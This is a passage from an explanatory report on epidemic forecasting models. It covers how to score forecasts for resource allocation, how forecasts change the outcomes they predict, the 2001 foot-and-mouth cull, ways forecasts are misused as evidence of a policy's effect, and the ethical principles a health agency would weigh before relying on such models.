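| Division by population, without a forecast | 865 | – |
| Forecast Hub ensemble | 873 | 159 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 |

JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best weighted interval score (WIS) of the ten models, but allocating resources by its forecasts would have left twice as much avoidable need unmet as using CU-select's. JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts were closer to the outcome in many states, but they would have sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were too low, but they reflected the states' relative needs more accurately.

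This was a single date. Over 13 weeks the two scores agreed better, and the same four models led on both. More worryingly, no individual model beat allocating supplies in proportion to population over that period. Only the hub's ensemble did, with an average avoidable unmet need of 389, compared with 464 for the population-based allocation. An agency that wants to allocate supplies with a general model should first check that the model beats allocation by population.

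The exercise is limited because the stock was imaginary and the teams did not know that anyone would score their forecasts this way. Results also depend on how scarce the resource is. The division matters little when supplies far exceed the need, because almost any division meets it, or when there are hardly any supplies, because almost any division uses them all.

The score also ignores fairness, as Gerding and colleagues acknowledge. If two states each need 100 courses and the agency has only 100, sending all of them to one state earns a perfect score of 0, because no course goes to waste. An evaluator should also report the share of each group's need that was met. That share would still be based on reported need, which understates actual need in undercounted districts.

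### When the forecast changes the outcome

The allocation score applies to resources such as beds and ventilators, which treat patients but don't change how many people fall ill. Vaccines, public warnings and restrictions do, so a forecast that prompts them can affect the number it predicts.

Suppose that next month's admissions will be

$$y = 1000 - 0.4f$$

where f is the published forecast. A higher forecast makes people more careful, and for each forecast admission this prevents 0.4 of an admission. A forecast of 1,000 then leads to 600 admissions. It looks badly wrong, but it prevented 400 admissions. This is a self-defeating forecast.

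*Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in the 1920s that this kind of influence made economic forecasting futile. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied that a forecaster could in principle find a forecast equal to the outcome it causes. In the example, solving f = 1000 − 0.4f gives a forecast of 714, which leads to 714 admissions.

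The forecast of 714 is perfectly accurate and would get the better score on any accuracy measure, but 114 more people enter hospital than after the forecast of 1,000. A more accurate forecast can therefore be less beneficial. The forecast of 1,000 is not necessarily better overall, since precautions have downsides. The example is also not a good argument for exaggeration, because if people notice that forecasts are always too high, they may stop responding, and the 0.4 would shrink.

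Sometimes no forecast can be right. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many COVID-19 cases is above one half. Distancing always leads to few cases, and its absence always leads to many. A forecast of 80 per cent therefore results in few cases, while a forecast of 30 per cent results in many.

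The paper's solution is to publish two forecasts, one for each action. "Few cases with distancing, many without" is correct whatever the government does. However, only the forecast for the action taken can be checked against events. Making both forecasts also requires knowing how distancing affects cases, which a model trained only to continue time series may not have learned.

### Why accuracy afterwards is not enough

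A harmful forecast can also appear to succeed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it.

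Suppose that when everyone received radiotherapy, 60 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 per cent of those with fast-growing tumours survived for six months. Under the new policy, survival stays at 60 per cent for patients with slow-growing tumours but falls to 20 per cent for those with fast-growing ones. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, because using it has harmed the patients it predicted would do badly.

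An epidemic forecast could contribute to the harm it predicts. If a forecast predicts a severe outbreak in a district, and officials decide that the district is beyond help and send its vaccines elsewhere, the outbreak there will grow and the forecast will look right.

The opposite mistake is to withdraw a useful model because its accuracy has fallen. If officials had treated the forecast of 1,000 admissions as a failure and stopped publishing forecasts, they would have given up a model that had prevented 400 admissions.

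van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a stronger result about calibration, which means that among patients given a 40 per cent chance of survival, 40 per cent survive. In their simplified setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not improved any treatment decision. Either doctors treated everyone as before, or they changed the treatment only where it made no difference. Had they changed anything important, survival would have moved away from the prediction.

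This result applies when the action changes the number being forecast, as vaccination or a lockdown does. It does not apply to bed planning, because preparing more beds does not change how many people need them, so a forecast can guide the planning well and stay accurate. An agency should therefore ask whether its response could change the number being forecast before it treats accuracy as a sign of success.

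*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that when predictions influence events, they can match outcomes exactly on average but explain none of the variation between them. For example, if a forecaster gave every district a 50 per cent chance of a surge and half of them then had one, the forecasts would be calibrated, but officials could not use them to decide which districts to help.

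Comparing outcomes with and without the forecast would give better evidence. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some groups of caregivers access to the model. A similar trial for epidemics might give forecasts to randomly chosen health departments and compare how often hospitals run short in areas with and without them. Such a trial would be harder to run when forecasts guide vaccination or restrictions, because infections cross boundaries and a good response in one county also protects its neighbours.

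### Retraining on outcomes after an intervention

Outcomes after an intervention become data for the next forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that influence events, warns that retraining a model after successful interventions can lead it to underestimate the risk to people who do not receive them.

Suppose weekly admissions would rise from 100 to 200, 400 and then 800 without any response. A forecast of this surge prompts a vaccination campaign and advice to stay at home, and admissions instead run 100, 200, 250 and 200. If this happens for several winters, the data will contain only surges that slow after the second week. The next time admissions reach 200, a model retrained on these data will forecast 250 for the following week. Officials may then see no need to act, in which case admissions would rise to 400 and then 800.

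Testing the retrained model on past winters would not reveal the problem if officials had intervened in those winters too, because the model would score well until the first winter in which they did not intervene.

In the example where a forecast of f leads to 1,000 − 0.4f people needing beds, suppose developers retrain the model each season so that its next forecast equals the last outcome. The forecasts are then 1,000, 600, 760, 696 and 722, and they eventually settle at 714, where the model seems almost perfect. But if the health department loses its budget for the response, or the public stops listening, 1,000 people will need beds in hospitals that have prepared for 714.

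An all-or-nothing response can keep the forecasts from settling on one value. Suppose officials act only when the forecast is above 700, and acting cuts admissions from 1,000 to 400. A forecast of 1,000 then leads to 400 admissions. After retraining on that result, the model forecasts 400, so nobody acts and 1,000 people are admitted. The forecasts keep alternating between 1,000 and 400 and are wrong every season.

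A zero-shot general model forecasts from the recent history that users give it, without being retrained. If the last five surges faded because officials intervened, the model's input contains five surges that faded but not the reason. Developers may also use these records to pretrain the next version.

Some researchers try to forecast the response itself. *Performative Time-Series Forecasting* (2023) presents FPS, a method designed to anticipate such shifts, and reports that it reduced errors in COVID-19 forecasts by an average of 16.3 per cent. In a case study of the Omicron wave, it detected changes in the trend sooner than conventional models. These results do not show that forecasts caused the shifts. People may have reacted to the news or to friends falling ill instead, and a method that captures any delayed reaction could have improved the forecasts.

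### The 2001 foot-and-mouth cull

Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic is a well-documented case of models influencing a drastic intervention. These mechanistic models simulated the spread of the virus from farm to farm and projected the epidemic's course under different control policies.

The models supported killing livestock on farms next to infected ones, even if the animals seemed healthy. David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the modelling had projected "what the outcome would be" under various controls. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) criticises this wording because it leaves no room for uncertainty, unlike a scientific paper that described the same model more modestly, as a way to explore the expected effects of different policies.

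The government officially introduced the cull of neighbouring farms (the contiguous cull) on 27 March 2001. Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, report that the target was to kill animals on an infected farm within 24 hours of a report and those on farms at risk within 48 hours. Officials rarely met the target, and from 26 April they exempted some cattle and rare breeds. By the end of the epidemic there had been 2,026 infected farms, and officials had culled animals on another 8,570 farms as a precaution, some of them under other policies, such as a cull of sheep within 3 kilometres of infected farms.

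Whether the contiguous cull helped is still disputed. Tildesley and colleagues simulated the epidemic with and without it:

| Policy | Farms losing livestock | Duration in days |
|---|---|---|
| No contiguous cull | 13,145 | 346 |
| Cull of the lowest-risk neighbours | 11,405 | 234 |
| Cull of randomly chosen neighbours | 10,413 | 208 |
| Cull of all neighbours | 9,223 | 195 |
| What happened in 2001 | 10,598 | 220 |

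On these figures, the cull saved about 1,700 farms even though it was badly targeted. It fell mainly on small sheep farms, when cattle farms were at higher risk. Tildesley and colleagues estimate that the poor targeting led to the loss of another 1,000 to 2,000 farms.

Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011), in *Destructive tension*, reject the case for the cull. They argue that the traditional slaughter of infected herds and a ban on moving livestock had brought the spread under control seven days before the contiguous cull began. They also consider the models severely flawed because they relied on data from dissimilar epidemics, inaccurate livestock numbers and highly improbable assumptions about how herds become infectious. Officials tested sheep killed in the 3-kilometre cull and found infection in only one flock. Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical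 models*, similarly blame a policy driven by unvalidated models.

Neither side's evidence settles the question. The simulations use an adapted version of a model from 2001, with parameters estimated from the same epidemic, so they are not an independent check on the original advice. Their 95 per cent range without the contiguous cull is 9,499 to 16,188 farms, which includes the 10,598 that actually lost livestock. The critics' point about timing does not show that the cull was useless, because an extra measure can end an epidemic sooner even if it is already shrinking. The official Lessons to be Learned Inquiry's *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (2002) accepted that the culls of apparently healthy animals had contributed to disease control, though it found decision-making about them "haphazard and messy".

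The epidemic's decline after 27 March also doesn't show whether the models or the critics are right, because cases would have fallen under both accounts. The cull may have prevented a much larger epidemic, as the models implied, or the epidemic may have declined anyway, as the critics argue.

Tildesley and colleagues conclude that culling too little is far riskier than culling too much, an argument that resembles the planning rule for beds. In simulated outbreaks starting in Cumbria, which has many livestock farms close together, the contiguous cull reduced the average number of farms losing animals from 9,207 to 6,018. In outbreaks starting in Surrey, it raised the average from 30 to 32. The argument is persuasive if the aim is to protect as many farms as possible, but counting farms gives a smallholding the same weight as a large dairy farm and leaves out everyone who does not farm.

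The omission matters because other people bore much of the cost of the epidemic. The National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002) counted more than six million slaughtered animals, over two million of them killed for welfare reasons rather than disease control. It put the cost at over £3 billion for the public sector and over £5 billion for the private sector. Tourism and related businesses lost between £4.5 billion and £5.4 billion in revenue, partly because local authorities closed footpaths and partly because of pictures of burning carcasses. The Lessons to be Learned Inquiry found that farmers received compensation for culled animals, while tourist businesses received very little. Farmers who kept their animals but could not move them received nothing.

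These costs came from the whole epidemic and the response to it, so they should not all be attributed to the models. A larger epidemic might also have kept tourists away for longer.

### COVID-19 and Ebola

Models also influenced the response to COVID-19, although individual decisions are harder to trace to a single projection. Zachreson, Savulescu and colleagues write in *Ethical frameworks should be applied to computational modelling of infectious disease interventions* (2024) that governments used models to guide and justify lockdowns and other measures, especially early on, when they had to act before anyone understood how the virus spread. These models simulated transmission under different policies and were not general forecasting models.

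The early models typically left out voluntary changes in behaviour, which can make a lockdown look more effective than it is. Suppose that 1,000 people would need hospital care if nobody changed their behaviour, 600 if people avoided crowds on their own, and 400 under a lockdown. A model without voluntary caution would estimate that the lockdown prevents 600 admissions, when it prevents only 200. The lockdown might still be justified, but the government would be weighing its harms against three times the true benefit. Later models included voluntary behaviour, and according to Zachreson and colleagues, such work influenced Denmark's move away from mandatory measures after the Omicron variant appeared.

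Most models also left out the harms of the measures, so a policy could look best because the model counted only harm from COVID-19. Zachreson and colleagues note that lockdowns suppressed several waves of infection, but cancer screening fell, and families with children and people who could not work from home carried more of the burden. India's national lockdown displaced migrant workers from the cities. Disagreement over such policies is therefore partly about values, and a more accurate forecast of infections would not resolve it.

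Boden and McKendrick write that published models of the 2014 Ebola epidemic gave imprecise ranges for the number of infections, and that such imprecision can lead agencies to spend money in the wrong places and can damage public trust. They do not measure either effect, and they accept that preparing for the worst case can be worthwhile. Under the planning rule, if two forecasts both have a median of 100 patients but their 0.9 quantiles are 150 and 400, the second calls for 250 more beds. Paying for the extra beds is reasonable if the uncertainty is unavoidable, but wasteful if a better model or better data could have reduced it.

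Boden and McKendrick also point out that models face few of the checks that regulators require for drugs and medical devices, and that there is no mechanism for evaluating afterwards whether a model's advice worked. If a general forecasting model led a health department to close a ward too early, the episode might appear in the records only as a staffing shortage. A lack of documented cases of harm would therefore be weak evidence that such models are safe.

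## How can epidemic forecasts be misused?

Misuse means using a forecast for a purpose it cannot support, or in a way that wrongs the people it describes. A hospital does not misuse a forecast by planning beds around it, even if the forecast turns out wrong. Much misuse is probably careless. For example, an analyst may change an input, see the forecast change, and report the difference as the effect of a policy. Misuse is deliberate when the person knows the use is wrong, as when an official publishes only the forecast that supports a decision already made. Careless and deliberate misuse can produce the same chart, so outsiders may not be able to tell which occurred.

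Some misuses are documented, meaning that someone has done them. Others are demonstrated, meaning that research tests show they can happen, and some are only conjectured.

### Reading a forecast as the effect of a policy

A forecast states what is likely if past patterns continue. It does not state what closing schools would change. Suppose a record covers 20 weeks. In half of them officials knew that a wave was coming, and they usually closed schools in those weeks:

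| | Schools closed | Schools open |
|---|---|---|
| Wave coming | 9 weeks, cases grew 20% | 1 week, cases grew 60% |
| No wave coming | 1 week, cases fell 25% | 9 weeks, no change |
| Average | 15.5% growth | 6% growth |

Closing schools cut the following week's cases by a quarter in both situations, but cases still grew faster on average when schools were closed. A forecast of more cases after a closure may therefore be right, because a closure is a sign that officials expect a wave. The forecast is badly wrong as advice on whether to close schools, because closing them reduces cases.

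Let Y be growth in cases, x the school policy and z whether a wave is coming. The forecast and the effect of a decision use different averages:

$$E[Y \mid x] = \sum_z E[Y \mid x,z]\,P(z \mid x), \qquad E[Y \mid do(x)] = \sum_z E[Y \mid x,z]\,P(z)$$

Here do(x) means that someone sets the policy regardless of the outlook. The average on the left gives growth of 15.5 per cent with schools closed and 6 per cent with schools open. The average on the right gives a fall of 2.5 per cent with schools closed and growth of 30 per cent with schools open. The wave is a confounder, a common cause of the policy and the outcome.

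*Causal Inference Using Augmented Epidemic Models* (2024) explains that confounding is normal in epidemics because past outcomes typically affect both later outcomes and later interventions. Including the full history of interventions in a model does not remove this confounding, according to *Time-varying confounding in epidemic intervention evaluations* (2025). A standard remedy, the g-formula, averages over the confounders as they change over time, but it works only if researchers have measured and modelled them properly.

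This misuse occurs in published research. *Forecasting and what-if analysis of new positive COVID-19 cases* trained forecasting models, though not general ones, on Italian data about cases, mobility and restrictions, then varied the restrictions to produce what-if forecasts. It concluded that the results "seem to confirm" that total lockdowns or total reopening may generally not be adequate. The paper acknowledges that it left out many social, economic and environmental variables that may be crucial. Without them, the forecasts cannot support even a cautious conclusion about lockdowns.

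### General models give associations too

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested this on four general models. Bai generated artificial series in which raising a control by one unit raised the outcome by exactly one. In some histories a hidden cause drove both the control and the outcome, and in others the control varied at random, as in an experiment. Bai then asked each model for two forecasts with different future values of the control and treated the difference as the model's estimate of the effect. If a model had found the true effect, the gap between its estimates for the two kinds of history would be 0.

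| Model | Gap, common cause hidden | Gap, common cause supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with added inputs | 0.95 | 0.78 |

TabPFN-TS and TimesFM were tested on fewer cases, so the table is not a ranking. A gap of 0.77 is large when the true effect is 1. No method could have avoided the problem entirely when the common cause was hidden. The last column is more worrying, because there the models received the past and future values of the common cause, and ordinary least-squares regression eliminated the gap.

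TimesFM without the added inputs had a gap of 0 only because its forecast did not depend on the control. So if a forecast stays the same when a user enters a lockdown into the model, this is not evidence that lockdowns have no effect.

Bai's tests used artificial series and two physical systems, not epidemics. On the physical systems, the models responded to real interventions two to five times too weakly, so the error can be in either direction. Extra training on artificial interventions cut the gap by 52 to 61 per cent and made ordinary forecasts only 1 to 3 per cent worse, but a user who downloads a standard version gets a model without that training.

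### Forecasting what would have happened without the policy

There is a more defensible way to evaluate a policy with a general model. The analyst gives the model only the data from before the policy began, forecasts what would have happened without it, and compares that forecast with what did happen. If y is the observed number of cases, y₀ the number there would have been without the policy, and ŷ the forecast of y₀, then

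$$y-\hat{y} = (y-y_0) + (y_0-\hat{y})$$

The left side is the estimated effect. It equals the true effect plus the whole of the forecast's error.

*Let Time Tell* (Cho, 2026) gives two conditions for such a comparison to be valid. People must not react before the policy starts, for example by crowding into bars on the last night before a closure. The relationship the model learned must also continue to hold afterwards, so nothing except the policy may change the expected course of the outcome. Cho recommends checking the method on earlier dates when no policy began, where the estimated effect should be about zero. Passing that check shows that the model forecasts well in ordinary times, but the check can't detect another change that happened at the same time as the policy.

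*Foundation time series models for forecasting and policy evaluation* applied general models to COVID-19 restrictions in Italy, RSV immunisation in France and synthetic epidemics. It also found good forecasting accuracy, and reports that TabPFN-TS estimated the policy effects accurately and matched an independent epidemiological study. These findings are encouraging, and Bai's results do not refute them, because a model does not need the policy as an input to forecast the untreated outcome. But the independent estimate could be wrong too, and the two studies could agree because they share an assumption. The true effect is known only in the synthetic epidemics, which include other changes at the same time as the policy only if their designer added them.

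Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues state in *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation*, a shorter account of the Italian work, that restrictions tightened during the surge of the Alpha variant in 2021. Suppose cases had been steady at 1,000 a week, the new variant would have raised them to 1,500, and the restrictions cut that by 40 per cent to 900. A model given only the steady weeks would forecast 1,000, so the restrictions would seem to have prevented 100 cases a week when they prevented 600. If the variant was already spreading before the restrictions, the model might instead forecast too steep a rise, since people often become more careful on their own. The comparison would then overestimate the effect of the restrictions.

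The French test concerned the 2023 immunisation campaign in Paris. RSV seasons vary in size even without immunisation, so a mild one would make the campaign look more effective than it was. Comparing infants with children just too old for the campaign would help, because both groups live through the same season. The comparison would be imperfect, since protecting infants may also reduce infections among their older siblings.

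Governments often introduce several measures at once, so a forecast can be misused to credit one measure with the effect of all of them. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Prediction in Epidemic Time Series with Time-Varying Interventions*, Mu, Yan and colleagues (2026) simulated COVID-19 in 158 US counties over 168 days. Closing schools prevented an average of 551 cases per 100,000 people, restricting workplaces prevented 6,013, and doing both prevented 6,614. An analyst who compared the outcome under both measures with a forecast with no measures, and credited the difference to school closures, would overstate their effect twelvefold. These figures come from a simulator in which a strong policy removes at least three-quarters of contacts at school or work, and they are not estimates of what real closures achieved.

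### Good forecasts can give bad estimates of effects

Mu and colleagues also used their simulated counties, where the true effects are known, to test seven methods, none of them a general forecasting model. When only the workplace policy varied, the method that predicted cases best (error of 0.74 on normalised data) was the worst at estimating the policy's effect (error of 1.00). TE-CDE, which was designed for what-if questions, estimated the effect best (0.56) but had one of the worst prediction errors (1.95).

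A method can predict case counts more accurately than another and still be worse at estimating a policy's effect. If a method predicts 50 cases too many both with and without the policy, the errors cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other. A method that is 10 cases too high in one prediction and 10 too low in the other predicts better but gets the effect wrong by 20. Good forecasting scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can evaluate policies. The mismatch between predicting well and estimating effects well was much weaker when both policies varied, since the best predictor was then also second best at estimating effects.

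The choice of forecasting model can even reverse the estimated effect of a policy. *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy*, a set of teaching slides, evaluates a tobacco tax that California introduced in 1989. Extending a straight line through the pre-tax data suggests that the tax cut smoking by 28.3 packs on average, while an ARIMA model chosen by a standard criterion suggests that it *raised* smoking by 4.5 packs. The slides treat the ARIMA result as a mistake, but an analyst with no other evidence might not have known which estimate to distrust.

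Long forecasts make this worse, because they leave more time for other things to change. *Evaluating the long-term impact of COVID-19-associated public health interventions* used data up to December 2019 to forecast seven diseases in China for the next 43 months. It attributes declines in five of them, including dengue and malaria, to the COVID-19 measures. For dengue, it estimated 468 fewer cases, with a 95 per cent interval from 1,531 fewer to 597 more. Only one of the seven intervals excludes zero, and that disease increased. People may also have avoided clinics during the pandemic, in which case some of the apparent declines were in diagnosis rather than disease.

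### Simulators that represent interventions

Some researchers propose learned simulators instead, often called world models. *EpiWorld* (2026) gives the basic form, in slightly simplified notation:

$$\hat{X}_{t+1} = f(X_t, S, a_t, G)$$

X is the state of the epidemic, a is the policy, and S and G hold other information about the places and how they are connected. The simulator predicts one step, a language model chooses the next policy, and the process repeats. A user can then compare several policies from the same starting point, which a forecast of a single series does not allow.

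Including the policy as a separate variable in the equation does not remove confounding. If the simulator learns f from data in which strict rules accompany rising cases, it can learn the same misleading association as a forecasting model. Avoiding this requires experiments, measured confounders, or reliable knowledge of how the disease spreads.

*Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) argues for such simulators and tests one built from a language model fine-tuned on US COVID-19 data. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, proposed policies for all 50 states over six weeks from September 2022. Hospitalisations fell by 46.5 per cent under its policies, compared with 37.1 per cent under the states' actual policies. When the researchers used the simulator's results to refine another model's instructions, the reduction reached 48.7 per cent. Nobody carried out the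 proposed policies, so the 46.5 and 48.7 per cent figures are the simulator's predictions and don't show that the language models chose better than the states did. Searching for the policy with the best simulated result will also tend to find policies whose effects the simulator overestimates.

Other projects test their simulators more directly. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) gave its model the policies that a government later adopted, but withheld the hospital admissions that followed. This tests the model's projections for the adopted policies, but not for the lockdowns that never happened. *SL-BiLEM* (2026) reports accurate estimates in 27 synthetic experiments with known effects. Such tests are useful, but they are easier to pass if the synthetic epidemics follow the same rules as the model.

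Learned simulators are more promising than zero-shot forecasts for policy questions, because critics can at least inspect and vary the simulators' assumptions about an intervention. But presenting a simulated effect as a measured one would also be misuse.

### Publishing the convenient forecast

Building an epidemic model used to require some expertise. With general forecasting models, anyone with one series of counts can produce a dozen forecasts in an afternoon, and an official or campaigner can publish the one that supports their position.

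Publishing only the lowest of several forecasts introduces bias even if none of the models is biased. Suppose ten models are each right on average, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 20 per cent, and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The lowest of the ten forecasts will be about 31 per cent too low on average, or about 22 per cent too low if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

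A forecaster can choose the length of history and the starting date as well as the model. Five models, four lengths of history and three starting dates give 60 forecasts. Each could look reasonable on its own, and readers shown only one would have no way of knowing about the other 59. A single forecast can also be quoted selectively. For late November 2026, someone could have quoted the FluSight ensemble's range as "up to 34,400" admissions to cause alarm or "as few as 8,300" to reassure.

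Müller, Padberg and colleagues, in *Uncertainty and inconsistency of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical intervention effects*, re-examined Germany's official evaluation of its COVID-19 measures with nine competing statistical methods and found inconsistent effects. Someone who wanted to defend or attack a measure could have chosen the method that best supported their case and published only its results. The study does not show that anyone did this, and it does not involve general models. The claim that general models will make selective publication more common is therefore a conjecture, but it is plausible because each extra forecast takes almost no extra work with them.

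Analysts can also select forecasts without meaning to mislead. An analyst who expects cases to fall may treat a forecast of rising cases as a mistake, change the settings, and stop once the forecast looks sensible. Forecast hubs limit this because teams must submit before the outcome is known, and the submission stays on record. A forecast in a press release has no such record unless its author keeps one.

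### Forecasts used against the people they describe

A general model can forecast cases for a neighbourhood, a school or a religious congregation as easily as for a whole state, if someone has the case counts. A state forecast reveals little about any particular person, but as the group gets smaller, it becomes easier to blame or exclude its members.

An employer can misuse even an accurate forecast for an area by using it to judge individuals. For example, a model might forecast that 2 per cent of people in a "hotspot" will be infected next week, compared with 1 per cent elsewhere. An employer who turned away 100 applicants from the hotspot would reject about 98 people who would not be infected. The same number of applicants from elsewhere would include, on average, only one fewer infected person.

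A district may also be labeled a hotspot because it tests more. If two districts are equally affected, only the one that detects more of its infections may appear on the map. Its residents would then face stigma because they were more willing or able to get tested. If they avoid tests as a result, the counts will fall and the next forecast will be too low.

Memon and colleagues list stigma, distrust and policy incentives among the reasons people misreport or withhold health information. They cite a study in Kenya in which 12 per cent of people reported not wearing masks, while direct observation found that nearly 90 per cent did not comply. In their simulation, such misreporting led authorities to overestimate compliance and respond too weakly, so the epidemic took longer to control. A published hotspot forecast could create stigma that leads to less testing, though this is conjecture.

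Policing based on hotspot forecasts is a conjectured misuse too. Officials might send more patrols to enforce distancing in a district with a high forecast. The patrols would record more violations there simply because more officers were looking, and those records could then seem to justify the extra patrols. Even an accurate forecast of infections would not show that residents were breaking rules, since crowded housing or essential work could explain the cases just as well.

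Forecasting models can also be used to single out individuals for quarantine. *Koopman Representations for Early Outbreak Warning and Minimal Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) searches simulated outbreaks for one person whose quarantine on a particular day would prevent a major outbreak. In at least one of its six illustrative cases, the quarantine only reduced and delayed the peak. A health department cannot replay a real outbreak with a single change, as researchers can in a simulator, so it would be confining someone without ever being able to check the effect. The search is demonstrated in simulation. Its use on real people is conjectured and would require detailed records of who meets whom.

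In January 2021, Singapore's government confirmed that police could obtain data from TraceTogether, its COVID-19 contact-tracing programme, although it had earlier assured the public that the data would be used only for contact tracing. TraceTogether did not make forecasts, but location data collected for forecasting could be reused in the same way. The risk comes mainly from the input data. A general model needs only weekly totals to make a forecast, and these usually reveal nothing about a named person. Adding individual movement records would create a new privacy risk for what might be a small gain in accuracy.

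### Betting on disease

Prediction markets let people bet on future events, and the prices imply probabilities. Polymarket now offers bets on US influenza hospitalisation rates and measles counts. On current evidence, quoting these prices as reliable forecasts would be a misuse.

*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compares 16 weekly influenza markets with the FluSight forecasts. The markets ranked in the bottom quarter of FluSight submissions, and the FluSight ensemble beat them on every score. On two of the three scores, the best mixture of ensemble and market gave the market no weight. For measles, a simple ARIMA model had log scores about 34 per cent better than the market's.

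Some prices were irrational. The influenza markets concerned cumulative rates, which can't fall, yet traders in the first market put 7.84 per cent of the probability on rates below the latest published figure. That share later dropped to about 1 per cent.

The study covers only one platform and part of one influenza season. It also averages each market's scores over the market's whole life. Dudley and Magdaleno argue that this favours the markets, because later prices can draw on newer data than the forecasts did. But early prices could make the markets look worse if trading opened well before the teams submitted their forecasts. The measles result is harder to explain away, because traders could use the same counts as the ARIMA model and any other information they wanted.

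The study measures accuracy, not incentives, and the incentives described here are conjectured. The study argues that larger markets would put more money on the outcomes that public health tries to prevent, and could draw experts away from surveillance. Because the bets pay out on *reported* figures, someone who sees the counts early could profit from them, and someone who can influence when or how they appear would have a reason to do so. A trader could also publish an alarming forecast from a general model to move the price.

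The influenza markets are currently small. Weekly trading averaged between $15,000 and $25,000, compared with about $3.7 billion on the 2024 US election. Their size limits what anyone could gain by tampering with the data, but it probably also makes the price cheap to move, and someone could do that just to have a misleading number to quote. More money and better-informed traders might make the prices more accurate but also increase the reward for tampering.

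## What should be required before a health agency relies on a general model?

A health agency should require more evidence for a forecast that could lead to school closures than for one used to move a few nurses between wards. Neither the EU's AI Act nor guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO) sets a specific test for epidemic forecasts, so agencies have to write most of the requirements themselves. The ethical debate is mostly about models built for epidemics, but its main points also apply to general forecasting models.

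### Five principles applied to closing schools

Suppose a city plans to close its schools for two weeks whenever a model forecasts more than 400 hospital admissions over the next month. The city has 100,000 pupils, so they would miss a million school days in total. Epidemiologists estimate that the closure would prevent 60 admissions. They need separate evidence for that estimate, because a forecast does not show the effect of a policy.

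Proportionality requires the benefit to be large enough to justify the harm. Here the city loses about 17,000 school days for each admission prevented. If the forecast is twice as high as it should be and the closure prevents the same share of admissions, the loss rises to about 33,000 days per admission prevented.

The principle of least restriction favours a milder measure if it would achieve nearly as much. If masks and better ventilation would prevent 40 admissions, closing schools would prevent only 20 more, with 50,000 school days lost for each. *Ethical considerations in infectious disease modelling for public health policy* (Silva, Del Valle and Plank, 2025) recommends that modellers compare closures with such alternatives.

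The burdens of public-health measures should also fall fairly. According to Silva and colleagues, school closures often do the most harm to low-income and single-parent families, pupils with disabilities, and children who rely on school for meals or internet access. If 20,000 of the city's pupils depend on school lunches, closing schools for ten school days means 200,000 missed meals unless the city provides them another way. Some measures reduce total infections but increase them in one group, which a citywide forecast would not show.

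Transparency means publishing the threshold, the forecast, the date of the data and the model's past accuracy. Public justification also requires reasons that the people affected can examine and dispute. An agency that says "The model forecast 430 admissions" has explained why the rule applied, but not why the threshold is 400 or why children should bear the burden.

These principles can conflict, and the best policy depends on how much weight each gets. *Integrating ethics into infectious disease modelling*, an editorial by Zachreson, Miller and Savulescu (2025), describes a study of Hong Kong in which the best closure policy changed with the weights given to missed school days and screening costs. But the editorial also cites a review of COVID-19 vaccine allocation, which found that more equal health outcomes need not reduce the total benefit. Trade-offs were more common when researchers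 considered fairness in more than the burden of disease.

### Who should decide which error is worse?

Zachreson and colleagues argue that models used for policy contain value choices, so modellers should make them explicit. They imagine a model that compares four contact-tracing options, from no tracing to compulsory location tracking. If the model estimates both the illness each option prevents and the personal information it collects, officials can weigh one against the other. Modellers should also state which values the model leaves out.

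The opposing view is that modellers should supply forecasts and leave value judgements to officials, who are accountable for their decisions. Modellers are unelected, and one who raises a forecast out of caution presents a value judgement as a fact. Officials may also add their own margin without knowing that the forecast already includes one. If a hospital should plan for 170 patients, a forecaster who adds 20 per cent reports 204, and a manager who adds another 20 per cent staffs 245 beds.

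The two views are more similar than they seem, because Zachreson and colleagues want modellers to compare decisions within an ethical framework that others have helped to choose, rather than let developers set the priorities.

A forecaster can supply quantiles and leave an official to decide which error is worse. Suppose the 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles for the number of patients next week are 100, 130 and 170. Under the planning rule for beds, the official should prepare 100 beds if a missing bed is as bad as an empty one, 130 if it is three times as bad, and 170 if it is nine times as bad.

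A health agency cannot weigh the harms of different forecast errors itself if the forecaster supplies only one number. Preparing for a median forecast of 100 beds suits a hospital only if having one bed too few is as bad as having one too many, and a manager may not realise this. This problem affects LPTM, a general model pretrained partly on disease records, because Kamarthi and Prakash leave calibrated uncertainty to future work. Forecasting teams also make choices that officials may not notice, such as whether to forecast cases or deaths.

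Officials should therefore decide how much worse one error is than the other. Modellers should give them the full set of quantiles and disclose any choices already built into the forecast. It is best to do this before an outbreak. Zachreson and colleagues warn that in a crisis there may be no time to examine the values built into a model after it produces results, so they may shape the decision unnoticed.

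### Who is responsible when several organisations are involved?

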